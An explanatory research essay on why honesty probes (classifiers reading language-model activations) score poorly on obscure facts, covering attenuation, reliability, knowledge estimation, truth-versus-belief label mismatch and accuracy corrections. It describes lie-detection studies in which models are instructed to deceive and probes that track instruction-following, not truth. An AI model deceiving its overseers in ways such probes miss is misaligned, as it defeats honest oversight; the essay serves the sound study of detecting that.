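# Measurement error in honesty probes when a model is unsure of the facts

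## What does an honesty probe measure, and what is attenuation?

An honesty probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Depending on its design, the probe estimates either whether a statement is true or whether the model is asserting something it believes is false. Researchers build these probes because a model that never learned a fact and a model that knows it but lies can give the same wrong answer, and only their activations might differ.

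Probes separate well-known truths from well-known falsehoods quite well, but they often do much worse on obscure facts. The model may have no clear internal distinction between true and false for facts it barely learned in training. Or it may have one that the measurement blurs, because the probe's readings are noisy or because the labels record what is true in the world, which can differ from what the model represents as true. Anyone who wants to use probes as lie detectors needs to know whether a lower score is due to the model or the measurement.

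### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations. LLaMA2-7b, a 2023 model that features in much of the early work, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per token in each. A linear probe takes one layer and one token, usually the last token of the statement, multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the results:

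score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + constant

The h's are the activations and the w's are the weights. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe outputs "true". To find the weights, a researcher runs the language model on statements labeled true or false, stores the activations, and fits the probe's weights, but not the language model's, so that true statements score high and false ones low.

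Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built an early version in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, then trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, it averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b and 83% on LLaMA2-7b. Marks and Tegmark (2023) then showed in *The Geometry of Truth* that a weighted sum can be enough. The weights in their simplest probe were the difference between the average activations for true statements and for false ones. They also shifted activations along this direction during a computation, which made LLaMA-2 models treat false statements as true and vice versa.

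Some of that success could have come from wording alone. To test this, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on only the letters and words of the Marks and Tegmark statements, without any activations. On the two datasets that compare numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"), these classifiers were 97 to 99% accurate, so a probe's high accuracy there is little evidence that it detects truth. But when trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the wording classifiers scored 49% and the published probes 97%. That is decent evidence that truth probes pick up something beyond surface text, at least on easy facts.

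Plain accuracy is misleading when one class outnumbers the other. If 90% of replies are honest, a probe that labels every reply honest is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on honest replies and its accuracy on dishonest ones, so that probe scores 0.5 (100% on the first, 0% on the second). Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, report balanced accuracies from 0.68 to 0.93 for one lie probe across twelve models.

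AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means a perfectly reversed ranking. AUROC and accuracy can give different impressions of the same classifier. When Azaria and Mitchell tested sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, the last-layer classifier reached only 62% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.76. It ranked the sentences fairly well, but its threshold was too low. They chose a higher threshold using 30% of the sentences, which raised accuracy on the rest to 71%.

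### The puzzle in its original form

Azaria and Mitchell had already found the gap between topics in 2023. With LLaMA2-7b, they measured 92% accuracy on cities, 87% on companies, 78% on animals and 69% on chemical elements. With OPT-6.7b, accuracy was again much higher on cities and companies than on the other two. They conjectured that the training data of both models covered cities and companies well, but elements and less common animals poorly.

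That may be right, but they did not measure what the models knew, and one of their results doesn't fit the explanation well. The classifier scored 83% on their sixth topic, scientific facts that are common knowledge, such as that ice floats on water. That is well below its score on cities. Topics differ in sentence form as well as familiarity, so a classifier trained on five of them may transfer badly to the sixth for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

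Marks and Tegmark used cities of more than 500,000 people in widely recognized countries so that the models would very likely know whether each statement was true. We therefore can't assume that their high accuracies would hold for obscure facts. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) instead sampled the subjects of their statements by level of fame, so that famous names would not fill the dataset. With a million labels, the AUROC of a probe that reads every layer rose from 0.82 on a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.94 on one with 72 billion. Larger models know more facts, which could explain the rise, but it could also occur because larger models represent truth more cleanly.

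Some readouts remain accurate on obscure subjects. *SpanUQ* (2026) describes a method that estimates a model's uncertainty from its activations. Its AUROC was 0.953 for people whose Wikipedia pages draw more than 100,000 views a month and 0.937 for people with fewer than 10,000. This method measures uncertainty rather than truth, and a model's activations can carry a good signal of whether it is unsure but a poor signal of which answer is correct.

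### Truth, belief and lies

A truth probe predicts whether a statement is true, and a lie probe predicts whether the model is asserting something it believes is false. Belief here means only what the model treats as true, to some degree. The distinction hardly matters on familiar facts, where the model's beliefs mostly match the world, but it matters a great deal when the model has a fact wrong.

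*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Barack Obama, whose name appears next to "Chicago" so often in training text that a model may take it to be his birthplace. He was born in Honolulu. Suppose a model firmly believes he was born in Chicago. The statement "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" then has the truth label "false" and the belief label "true". A truth probe that tracks the model's belief perfectly will give the statement a high score, and the evaluation will count that as an error. If the model asserts the statement, it is mistaken but not lying, so a lie probe should not flag it. If the model answers "Honolulu" in order to deceive, it is lying even though the answer is true.

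Errors of this kind are hard to detect. Cheang and colleagues found that existing detectors on LLaMA-3 had AUROCs of only about 0.48 to 0.69 when separating correct answers from errors that rest on a strong association. The AUROCs were 0.86 to 0.93 for errors without such an association, where the model was more or less guessing. The researchers conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it stored, regardless of whether it is true.

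A label mismatch occurs when a statement's truth label differs from the model's belief. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that most work on truth probes ignores this possibility. Researchers label statements using maps and databases, then assume that the model would assign the same labels. For example, a map shows that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but nobody knows what a given model believes about the sentence, and it may never have seen the name in training. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe has a third category for statements that the model can neither support nor reject.

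Lie probes need from the start labels for what the model believes, and researchers tend to get them by excluding difficult cases. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and answered wrongly about a statement it otherwise gets right. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues sampled five answers to each question under an ordinary assistant prompt and dropped the questions where the model's answer disagreed with the facts. These rules are sensible because it is hard to estimate what a model knows, but the resulting scores describe how lie probes perform on facts the model knows well.

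### Attenuation

Measurement error is an old problem outside AI. Suppose a school wants to know how closely mathematical and verbal ability are correlated. It can't observe the abilities directly, so it gives every pupil a math test and a reading test on different days. Some pupils sleep badly before one test, some guess well, and one or two get a reading passage about their hobby. Such accidents affect scores on each test independently, so the scores correlate less than the abilities do. Statisticians call this weakening of the correlation "attenuation".

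How much a correlation shrinks depends on the reliability of each test. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, set out the standard definition for numbers that researchers compute from trained models. Each measurement is a stable target value plus noise that changes from one replicate to the next. For the school, a replicate is another version of the same test. For a probe, it might be a paraphrase of the statement or a retrained set of weights. Then:

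reliability = variance of target values ÷ (variance of target values + variance of noise)

At a reliability of 1, a fresh replicate would reproduce every difference between pupils or between statements, and at 0 it would reproduce none. Averaging raises reliability. If a single reading has reliability 0.5, the mean of four readings has reliability 0.8, because the noise variance drops to a quarter. Low values are common in work on language models. When Li and Ni used a single prompt arrangement to measure how difficult benchmark questions were for a model, reliability was at most 0.65 for every model they tried.

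The attenuation formula, which goes back to Charles Spearman in 1904, connects reliability to the correlation that a researcher sees:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Noise that is independent across the two tests adds nothing to their covariance, so the covariance of the test scores equals the covariance of the abilities. But noise increases the variance of each test's scores, so a test with reliability ρ has 1/ρ times the variance of the ability behind it. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, so the larger variances multiply it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which is the factor in the formula. With a true correlation of 0.75 and reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.64, the school would observe 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.54.

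This limits what a weak result can show. If two measures have reliabilities of 0.25 and 0.36, even a perfect relation between their targets appears as a correlation of 0.30. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), which measures how much individual components of a network matter, therefore does not count a small correlation as evidence that an association is absent when the reliability of an effect is below 0.3. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) estimates a noise-free value by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, but this correction becomes unreliable when reliabilities are low.

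The formula holds only if the noise averages to zero for every statement and the errors in the two measures are independent. Li and Ni show that the second condition fails for two scores from the same training run, whose errors correlated at +0.28. Shared errors raise the observed correlation, so they can hide attenuation or even outweigh it. Something similar could happen with probes if the probe score and the estimate of the model's knowledge come from the same wording of a question.

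### What goes into a probe score

For a single statement on a single replicate, the score has four parts:

score = constant + strength × belief + other stable content + readout noise

Strength is how much the score changes as the model's belief moves from "false" to "true". Readout noise is the variation in score between replicates. Some of it comes from phrasing and some from the probe's training, because weights fitted to few examples depend partly on which examples were used. Wu and Wei found that their probe needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best achievable error on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and 240 on a 72-billion-parameter model.

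Other stable content is everything else about a statement that the probe picks up consistently. Plausibility is the obvious candidate. In Marks and Tegmark's dataset of statements about Spanish translations, truth correlated at 0.95 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. When they inserted "not" into the statements, the correlation was −0.89. A probe that had learned only plausibility would score well on the first set and badly on the second. They trained a probe on likely and unlikely text, and it was accurate on datasets where probability and truth agree but worse than chance where the two conflict.

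Plausibility doesn't change between replicates, so it counts as signal in reliability. The "target value" in the definition of reliability is the belief term plus the other stable content, and repeated readings can't separate the two. A probe can therefore be highly reliable even if it measures something other than belief.

In one test by von Klinski and colleagues, a prompt asks for the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer breaks this instruction by using round brackets, while the wrong answer follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, every earlier probe but one ranked these answers worse than chance, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. Noise cannot explain these scores, because it pulls an AUROC toward 0.5. To score 0.03, a probe must strongly and consistently track something other than the truth, in this case apparently obedience to instructions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026)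 traces a related failure to training data in which the model always complies. A probe cannot learn from such data to distinguish the truth from the answer that the instructions prescribe, even though the truth can still be recovered from the activations.

### Four causes of a low score

Under the score model, a probe could do badly on poorly known facts for four reasons. The signal may be weak, so that activations for true and false statements barely differ. Readout noise may be large enough to hide a difference of normal size. The labels may not match the model's beliefs, in which case the error is in the labels rather than the score. Or the probe may be reading a feature other than belief.

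A probe's signal can be weak because the model never learned the facts, rather than because it represents its beliefs poorly. In that case its beliefs all lie near halfway between true and false, and there is little for any probe to find. Garg shows the equivalent in small transformers that pool the results of simulated studies, where the right answer can be computed. On a new kind of data, the share of variance that a probe could explain fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the maximum predictable from the full input fell from 0.82 to 0.47. As a share of what was predictable beyond a simple baseline, the probe recovered about as much as before (78%, then 82%), so its lower score need not mean that the representation was damaged. For real language models, Garg could not estimate this maximum and set it to 1.

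A low score from one probe doesn't prove that the signal is weak. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) applied probes trained on simple factual statements to harder tasks. The probes still worked on other factual recall, but their performance dropped sharply on most tasks that required counting, even though truth was still linearly decodable in at least one of those tasks. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad make the same point about single statements. A probe may give a probability of 0.5 because the model is unsure or because the probe cannot separate true statements from false ones, and without calibration the two cases look identical.

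A constructed example shows how alike the four causes can look. A probe is tested on well-known facts, and the model believes half the statements (coded +1) and disbelieves the other half (−1). The strength is 1, and the other stable content and the readout noise are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 0.25, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. Each case then changes one thing, by just enough to lower the AUROC to 0.76. The last column divides the correlation by the square root of the probe's reliability and treats the labels as exact.

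| What changes | AUROC | Correlation with the labels | Reliability of the score | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (well-known facts) | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Weak signal: strength falls to 0.354 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Readout noise: its variance rises to 3.75 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Wrong feature: variance of other stable content rises to 3.75 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
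| Label mismatch: 22.6% of labels contradict the belief | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.49 |

The correction for attenuation restores the correlation to 0.89 only when readout noise caused the drop. It barely changes the correlation for the probe that reads the wrong feature, because that probe has the highest reliability. It also doesn't fix label mismatch, since repeating the readings leaves the labels unchanged.

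In this table, the weak signal has a reliability of 0.60 and the noisy signal has a reliability of 0.25. This difference comes entirely from the other stable content. Without that content, a weak signal and a noisy one with the same AUROC would also have the same reliability, because both measures would depend only on the ratio of signal to noise.

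## How can we tell what a model knows?

To show that probes do worse on poorly known facts, a researcher first has to find out which facts a model knows poorly. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang et al., 2024) describes several benchmarks that skip this step and count questions based on Wikipedia as known to every model, because Wikipedia is usually part of the training text. But models don't retain everything they were trained on, so a given model doesn't know the answers to some of these questions. Knowledge measures fitted to a particular model are better, though they are noisy and each has gaps.

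### Counting correct answers

The most common measure is the share of correct answers when a model answers the same question many times. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, computed it for PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on questions such as "Who founded Science of Mind?" They asked each question with ten different prompts, each of which began with four randomly chosen example questions and answers of the same kind. For each prompt they recorded one greedy answer, which the model produces by always taking the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

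| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

The Unknown category was largely accurate. After further training on other questions, the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. That accuracy rose when the researchers classified questions using fewer than ten prompts, which means the category then included more questions the model could answer. Grading is a smaller source of error. Of 100 answers that did not exactly match the reference answer, ten were essentially correct but were phrased differently or were more or less specific.

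The share also depends on the type of question. In the training data, 56% of the questions about which country a place is in were HighlyKnown, compared with 5% of those about where a person was born. There are few countries to choose from, and a place's name often reveals its country. A plot of probe accuracy against this measure therefore partly compares different kinds of statement.

A more serious problem is that a model can get a share of zero for two different reasons. A model that names a new birthplace every time has no belief about it, while one that answers "Chicago" 160 times has a firm, false belief. Both count as Unknown, but a truth probe has little signal to find in the first case, and in the second the label doesn't match the model's belief. Recording how often the model repeats its most common answer would separate the two cases without extra sampling.

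A model may have stored a correct answer even if it never produces it in repeated sampling. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) defined knowledge as the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which a scoring method, such as a linear probe, ranks the correct answer higher. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Much larger models have trouble with recall too. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98% of the tested facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34% when answering directly and 11 to 12% when they could reason first.

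Ranking answers with a probe avoids the recall problem, but the knowledge measure is then itself an honesty probe. Using it to evaluate another honesty probe would be circular.

### The model's own estimate

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried two ways of getting the estimate from the model itself. For P(True), they showed the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", they trained the model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers per question, and if 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times as "I know" and 10 times as "I don't know".

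"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes classifiers that estimate P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer to a question. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a version trained only on trivia had an AUROC of 0.61 on a task where the model completes a passage, and its P(IK) scores there were almost all too low. Adding that task and two others to the training data raised the AUROC on passage completion to 0.85. Researchers therefore need to check P(IK) again on each new kind of question.

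P(IK) also counts lucky guesses as knowledge, because its training labels do. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100, which a model can get right about 75% of the time by picking at random. The same problem affects any measure based on the share of answers that are correct. On true-or-false statements, the usual material for truth probes, a share of 0.5 may reflect no knowledge.

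P(True) is closer to belief, since computing it doesn't require knowing the right answer. It is related to the output margin, the difference between the model's scores for answering yes and no. But P(True) is sensitive to how the question is asked. Kadavath and colleagues found that, without worked examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated and close to 50% for typical answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) cites later studies in which the reliability of such self-estimates depended strongly on the prompt and on the method of extracting a number.

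Gekhman and colleagues compared P(True) with their sampling method. For P(True), they marked a question as unknown if the model's score for the correct answer fell below some cutoff. When both methods marked the same number of questions as unknown, the model later answered far more of the ones chosen by P(True) correctly than the ones chosen by sampling. This was a preliminary test on one model, but it favors sampling when there is enough compute to run it.

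### Screening with a neutral prompt

Researchers who study lie probes usually need only a yes or no on whether a model knows the answer to a question, so they keep the questions it answers correctly when nothing pushes it to deceive, as von Klinski and colleagues did. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) kept a multiple-choice question only if the model chose the same letter in all ten replies. This rule doesn't require the answer to be correct, so it also keeps questions that the model consistently gets wrong, which is an advantage for a lie probe.

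This screen removes most facts the model is unsure of. A question passes the ten-reply rule with probability 0.90 if the model gives its preferred answer 99% of the time, 0.35 if it does so 90% of the time, and 0.03 if it does so 70% of the time.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also set out what they mean by belief, which few papers on probes do. They want to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. They say that a model believes a statement in a given context if at least one of these criteria holds:

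1. **Contextual evidence.** The context contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the output of a tool.
2. **Neutral elicitation.** The context contains some pressure or incentive that should lead the model, given its training, to deny the statement. With the smallest change that removes this pressure, the model makes the statement with high probability, and no competing incentive remains.
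3. **Training-instilled belief.** The model is known to predict some body of training text well, and it could only do so by internalizing that the statement is true.

The criteria work well for clear cases. If the context supplies the fact, it hardly matters whether the model already knew it, and if the fact is very famous, researchers don't need to test each model separately. The criteria are less useful for poorly known facts, because they identify some firm beliefs but do not measure partial ones. A model that gives an answer 60% of the time under a neutral prompt does not give it "with high probability", and a fact that appeared twice in its training data may have left its predictions almost unchanged. Beliefs instilled by training are also hard to verify in models trained to lie.

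A correct answer to a neutral question may not carry over to other contexts either. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which scientist was meant. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight setups with models from four families. In many of these cases, the model answered the relevant factual questions correctly when asked them separately. A study that relies only on the neutral question could therefore count an ordinary failure to use a fact as a lie.

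### Invented entities

Another approach is to ask about things that don't exist. No model could know the answers, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate the model's knowledge from samples. UnknownBench, one of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues describe, contains 13,319 questions. Half are unanswerable, and some of these are about non-existent concepts.

Gekhman and colleagues decided against using fake facts in their experiment. Most facts that a model doesn't know are about subjects that appeared in its training data. A model may have seen a person's name many times in training without learning where he was born, and an invented person would not trigger the associations it has with a real one. Giving a real person a false birthplace creates a different problem, because the model may know the true one. The statement would then contradict the model's knowledge instead of revealing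 a gap in it.

Statements that place invented cities in countries cannot give a meaningful AUROC for a truth probe, because all of them are false and there are no true statements to compare them with. Researchers can still use invented entities to test how a probe scores statements about which the model should have no belief.

### How many facts are uncertain?

In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on facts from Wikidata, programming libraries and mathematical solutions, sampling ten answers per fact. They call the share of correct answers "knowledge confidence", and they counted a fact as known if the correct answer was the most frequent one. Knowledge confidence clustered near 1 for known facts and near 0 for unknown ones, so they conclude that models are "rarely uncertain".

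If that is right, the model simply gets most poorly known facts wrong, and a random set of facts will include few that it half knows. Researchers studying partial belief would have to search for such facts deliberately. However, there are several reasons to think the true number of half-known facts is higher.

Part of the clustering follows from the definition. A fact counts as unknown only if some wrong answer appears more often than the correct one, so the correct one can appear at most four times in ten. The sampling settings also push shares toward the extremes. Feng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely answers likelier, and a top-p of 0.7, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least 70%. Suppose a model gives two one-word answers probabilities of 65% and 35%. The temperature setting raises the first to 71%, and the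 top-p setting then removes the second, so the model gives the first answer all ten times.

They also used only one prompt for each subject area. With ten prompts, Gekhman and colleagues placed 40% of questions between "always" and "never". The two results don't directly contradict each other, because a WeaklyKnown question may have had only one correct answer in 160. But for the 23% of questions in MaybeKnown, the greedy answer was correct with some sets of examples in the prompt and wrong with others, and a single prompt cannot reveal that variation.

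Finally, a model whose share of correct answers is near 0 can still be uncertain. For example, a model that spreads its guesses evenly over 20 cities is very uncertain, yet it is right only 5% of the time. The clustering shows that middling success rates were rare under these settings, but uncertainty may still have been common.

### Sampling noise

The noise in a small sample also depends on how clustered the true rates are. Let p be a fact's true rate, the share of the model's answers that would be correct over unlimited samples. If the samples are independent, the share correct in n samples has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) assumes this independence for repeated attempts at reasoning problems. It and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) both use a beta distribution to describe how p varies between questions.

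A beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1, and two numbers, a and b, set its shape. Beta(0.5, 0.5) piles up at both ends, roughly as Feng and colleagues found, though 41% of facts still have true rates between 0.2 and 0.8. Beta(2, 2) has a hump in the middle, and 79% of facts fall in that range. The standard formulas give:

variance of the true rates = ab ÷ [(a + b)²(a + b + 1)]

average variance of the noise = ab ÷ [n(a + b)(a + b + 1)]

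Reliability is the first divided by the sum of both. Most terms cancel, which leaves:

reliability = n ÷ (n + a + b)

| Samples per fact | Reliability with Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Reliability with Beta(2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Four samples per fact are therefore decent if the model mostly either knows a fact or doesn't, and poor if it half knows many of them. A researcher can't tell which applies from n alone, but the counts of correct answers contain the information. KR-21, a formula that Kuder and Richardson developed in 1937 for school tests and that *A new approach to reliability assessment based on Exploratory factor analysis* (2025) restates, needs only their average and variance:

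reliability = n/(n − 1) × [1 − n × m(1 − m) ÷ V]

Here m is the average share of correct answers and V is the variance across facts in the number of correct answers. With four samples, an average share of 0.5 and a variance of 2.5, KR-21 gives 4/3 × (1 − 1/2.5) = 0.8, the same as the beta formula for Beta(0.5, 0.5). KR-21 also avoids the errors that can come from fitting a curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that one fitting method, which first sorts the observed rates into bins, puts too much weight on low rates even when the true rates are uniform.

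Both formulas treat the samples as independent. Ten samples from one prompt are all affected by that prompt, so the result describes how reliably they measure the model's rate under that prompt. Reliability across prompts can be much lower.

### Noise flattens the knowledge slope

Suppose a researcher plots probe accuracy against the share of correct answers and fits a line with a slope of 0.20. Accuracy is then 20 percentage points higher for facts that the model always got right than for those it always got wrong. The slope of such a line is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the share. Under classical error, meaning noise that averages zero at every true rate and is unrelated to the probe's accuracy, the covariance stays the same while the variance of the share grows. The result is:

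observed slope = true slope × reliability of the knowledge measure

Unlike the formula for correlations, this one has no square root. Random error in the probe's accuracy scatters the points around the line without biasing its slope, so we correct only for noise in the knowledge measure. With four samples per fact, the corrected slope is 0.20 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 for Beta(0.5, 0.5) and 0.20 ÷ 0.5 = 0.40 for Beta(2, 2).

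This correction implies that the true fall in accuracy on poorly known facts is larger than the observed one, which counts against measurement error as the explanation for why probes do badly on them. Correcting for readout noise in the probe has the opposite effect, since a less noisy probe would score better on those facts. A study that makes only one of the two corrections can easily be misleading.

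### Errors from binning

Researchers often sort facts into bins instead of fitting a line, but measurement error affects bins too. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, there is a 1 in 16 chance that four samples will all be wrong and the fact will land in the "unknown" bin. If the true rates of correct answers follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, facts with k correct answers out of n have an average true rate of (a + k) ÷ (a + b + n). With Beta(2, 2), the true rates of facts with no correct answers out of four average 0.25, and 58% of them are above 0.2.

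The table applies this to the slope of 0.20, for a probe with an average accuracy of 0.80:

| | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Average true rate in the 0-of-4 bin | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Average true rate in the 4-of-4 bin | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Probe accuracy in the two bins | 0.70 and 0.90 | 0.70 and 0.90 |
| Probe accuracy at true rates of 0 and 1 | 0.675 and 0.925 | 0.60 and 1.00 |

The binned results are identical in the two columns, but on facts that the model truly never gets right, the probe is 67.5% accurate in one column and 60% in the other. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses the categories of Gekhman and colleagues but drops the two middle ones. This sharpens the contrast but leaves the misplaced facts in the outer bins. More samples make those bins more accurate. With 160 independent samples and a Beta(2, 2) distribution, the average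 true rate in the "never correct" bin falls to about 0.01. A precaution that takes less computation is to sort the facts using half of the samples and estimate each bin's true rate from the other half.

### Using the same samples twice

Sampled answers can also supply belief labels. If most of a model's answers to a question are correct, the researcher labels the corresponding true statement as believed, and otherwise as disbelieved. If these labels come from the same samples used to measure knowledge, the errors in the two measurements are correlated, because an unlucky draw makes the fact look less known and also gives it the wrong belief label.

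Suppose a model answers questions about each fact in a set correctly 60% of the time. A probe is tested on one true statement per fact, and it correctly detects that the model leans toward "true" on all of them. The researcher samples five answers per fact to measure what the model knows. For about 32% of the facts, at most two answers are correct, so the researcher classifies those facts as poorly known and their statements as disbelieved. The probe therefore scores 0% on those statements and 100% on the rest. A plot of probe accuracy against measured knowledge would show a very large effect, even though the model knows every fact equally well and the probe makes no mistakes.

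If the belief labels came from five fresh answers, the probe would score 68% in both groups and the effect would disappear. Dividing by reliability doesn't help, because the error isn't classical and the division would enlarge a slope that shouldn't exist. Even fresh answers share some error if they come from the same prompt, so it is safer to measure knowledge with one set of prompts and belief with another.

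## How much accuracy is lost when labels record the truth instead of the model's belief?

If labels record the truth, a probe that reads a model's beliefs perfectly is still marked wrong whenever the model is wrong, so its accuracy equals the share of statements the model gets right. That share might be 99% for capital cities and 60% for the birthplaces of minor painters, even though the probe reads the model's beliefs equally well on both topics.

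### The case against truth labels

Truth labels are popular because anyone can look them up. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that these labels are poor proxies for what a model knows, because the contents of its training text are often unknown and there is no simple way to check what it retained. A probe trained on people's labels may therefore learn to predict those labels rather than detect what the model represents as true.

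A probe that reproduces the labels can still mislead people about how sure the model is. Many linear probes output a distance from the boundary between true and false. Researchers often convert this distance to a number between 0 and 1, which makes it look like a probability, but a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the model is 80% sure.

The argument shows that mismatches can happen, but not how common they are. They are probably rare for famous cities. But Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's data also include much harder statements, such as "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors", which they took from a drug database and tested on models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Models of that size probably don't get all of these right. Their three-way probe has a category for statements the model has no information about, but its "true" and "false" categories are still based on database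 labels, which don't match the model's belief when that belief is false.

### Correcting the accuracy

Let q be the probability that the model's belief about a statement matches the truth, and let a be the probability that the probe reads the belief correctly. If the model wrongly believes a statement and the probe misreads that belief, the two errors cancel and the probe's output matches the truth label. So the evaluation counts the probe as right when it correctly reads a correct belief or misreads a wrong one:

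observed accuracy = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

We can multiply the probabilities like this only if the probe's errors are independent of the model's mistakes. Solving for a gives:

accuracy against belief = (observed accuracy + q − 1) ÷ (2q − 1)

The formula above is the special case, with equal error rates on positive and negative cases, of one that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. AI researchers now use the general formula to correct the verdicts of language models that grade other models' answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for a judge with separate error rates on positive and negative cases, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating those rates on a calibration set.

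Suppose a probe scores 0.58 on 400 statements about obscure facts. The table shows the corrected score for different values of q. The intervals account only for sampling error in the 0.58 and treat q as exact.

| q | Accuracy against belief | 95% interval | Accuracy against belief if q is 0.01 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.55 to 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.82 | 0.71 |
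| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 to 1.14 | 0.94 |
| 0.55 | 1.30 | 0.82 to 1.78 | 1.50 |

The same observed score could come from a mediocre probe or an excellent one, depending on q, the share of labels that match the model's belief, which is hard to measure. If the errors are independent, even a perfect probe cannot be expected to score above q. A score of 0.58 when q is estimated at 0.55 would therefore mean that q is really higher, that the errors are not independent, or that the score was high by chance.

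The correction becomes unstable as the model's beliefs approach coin flips, because it divides by 2q − 1, which approaches zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general rule for such corrections. Applied to probes, the rule means that the effect of an error in q grows with 1/(2q − 1) and the variance of the result grows with 1/(2q − 1)². When q falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the divisor falls from 0.8 to 0.2, which multiplies the effect of an error by 4 and the variance by 16. The correction is therefore least precise on poorly known facts, where it changes the result most and researchers most want it.

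Replacing an impossible estimate with the nearest possible value does not help much. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this with a classifier that judges whether two review comments are similar, setting negative estimates to zero. The classifier is quite accurate, with error rates of 13% and 3%, so negative estimates arise only when similar pairs are very rare. For the probe above, reporting 1.00 instead of 1.30 would suggest that the probe reads beliefs perfectly, when one of the inputs is probably wrong. It is better to redraw the error rates thousands of times along with the data, as the same paper does, so that the final interval includes uncertainty about both.

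A researcher who has a good belief label for every test statement doesn't need the correction formula, because they can score the probe against those labels directly. The formula is useful when q is estimated from other data, such as a separate sample of similar statements.

### The same correction for AUROC

Most studies of honesty probes report AUROC, for which Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved a similar result. Let α be the share of wrong labels among items marked positive, and β the share among items marked negative. Draw one item from each group. There are four possibilities:

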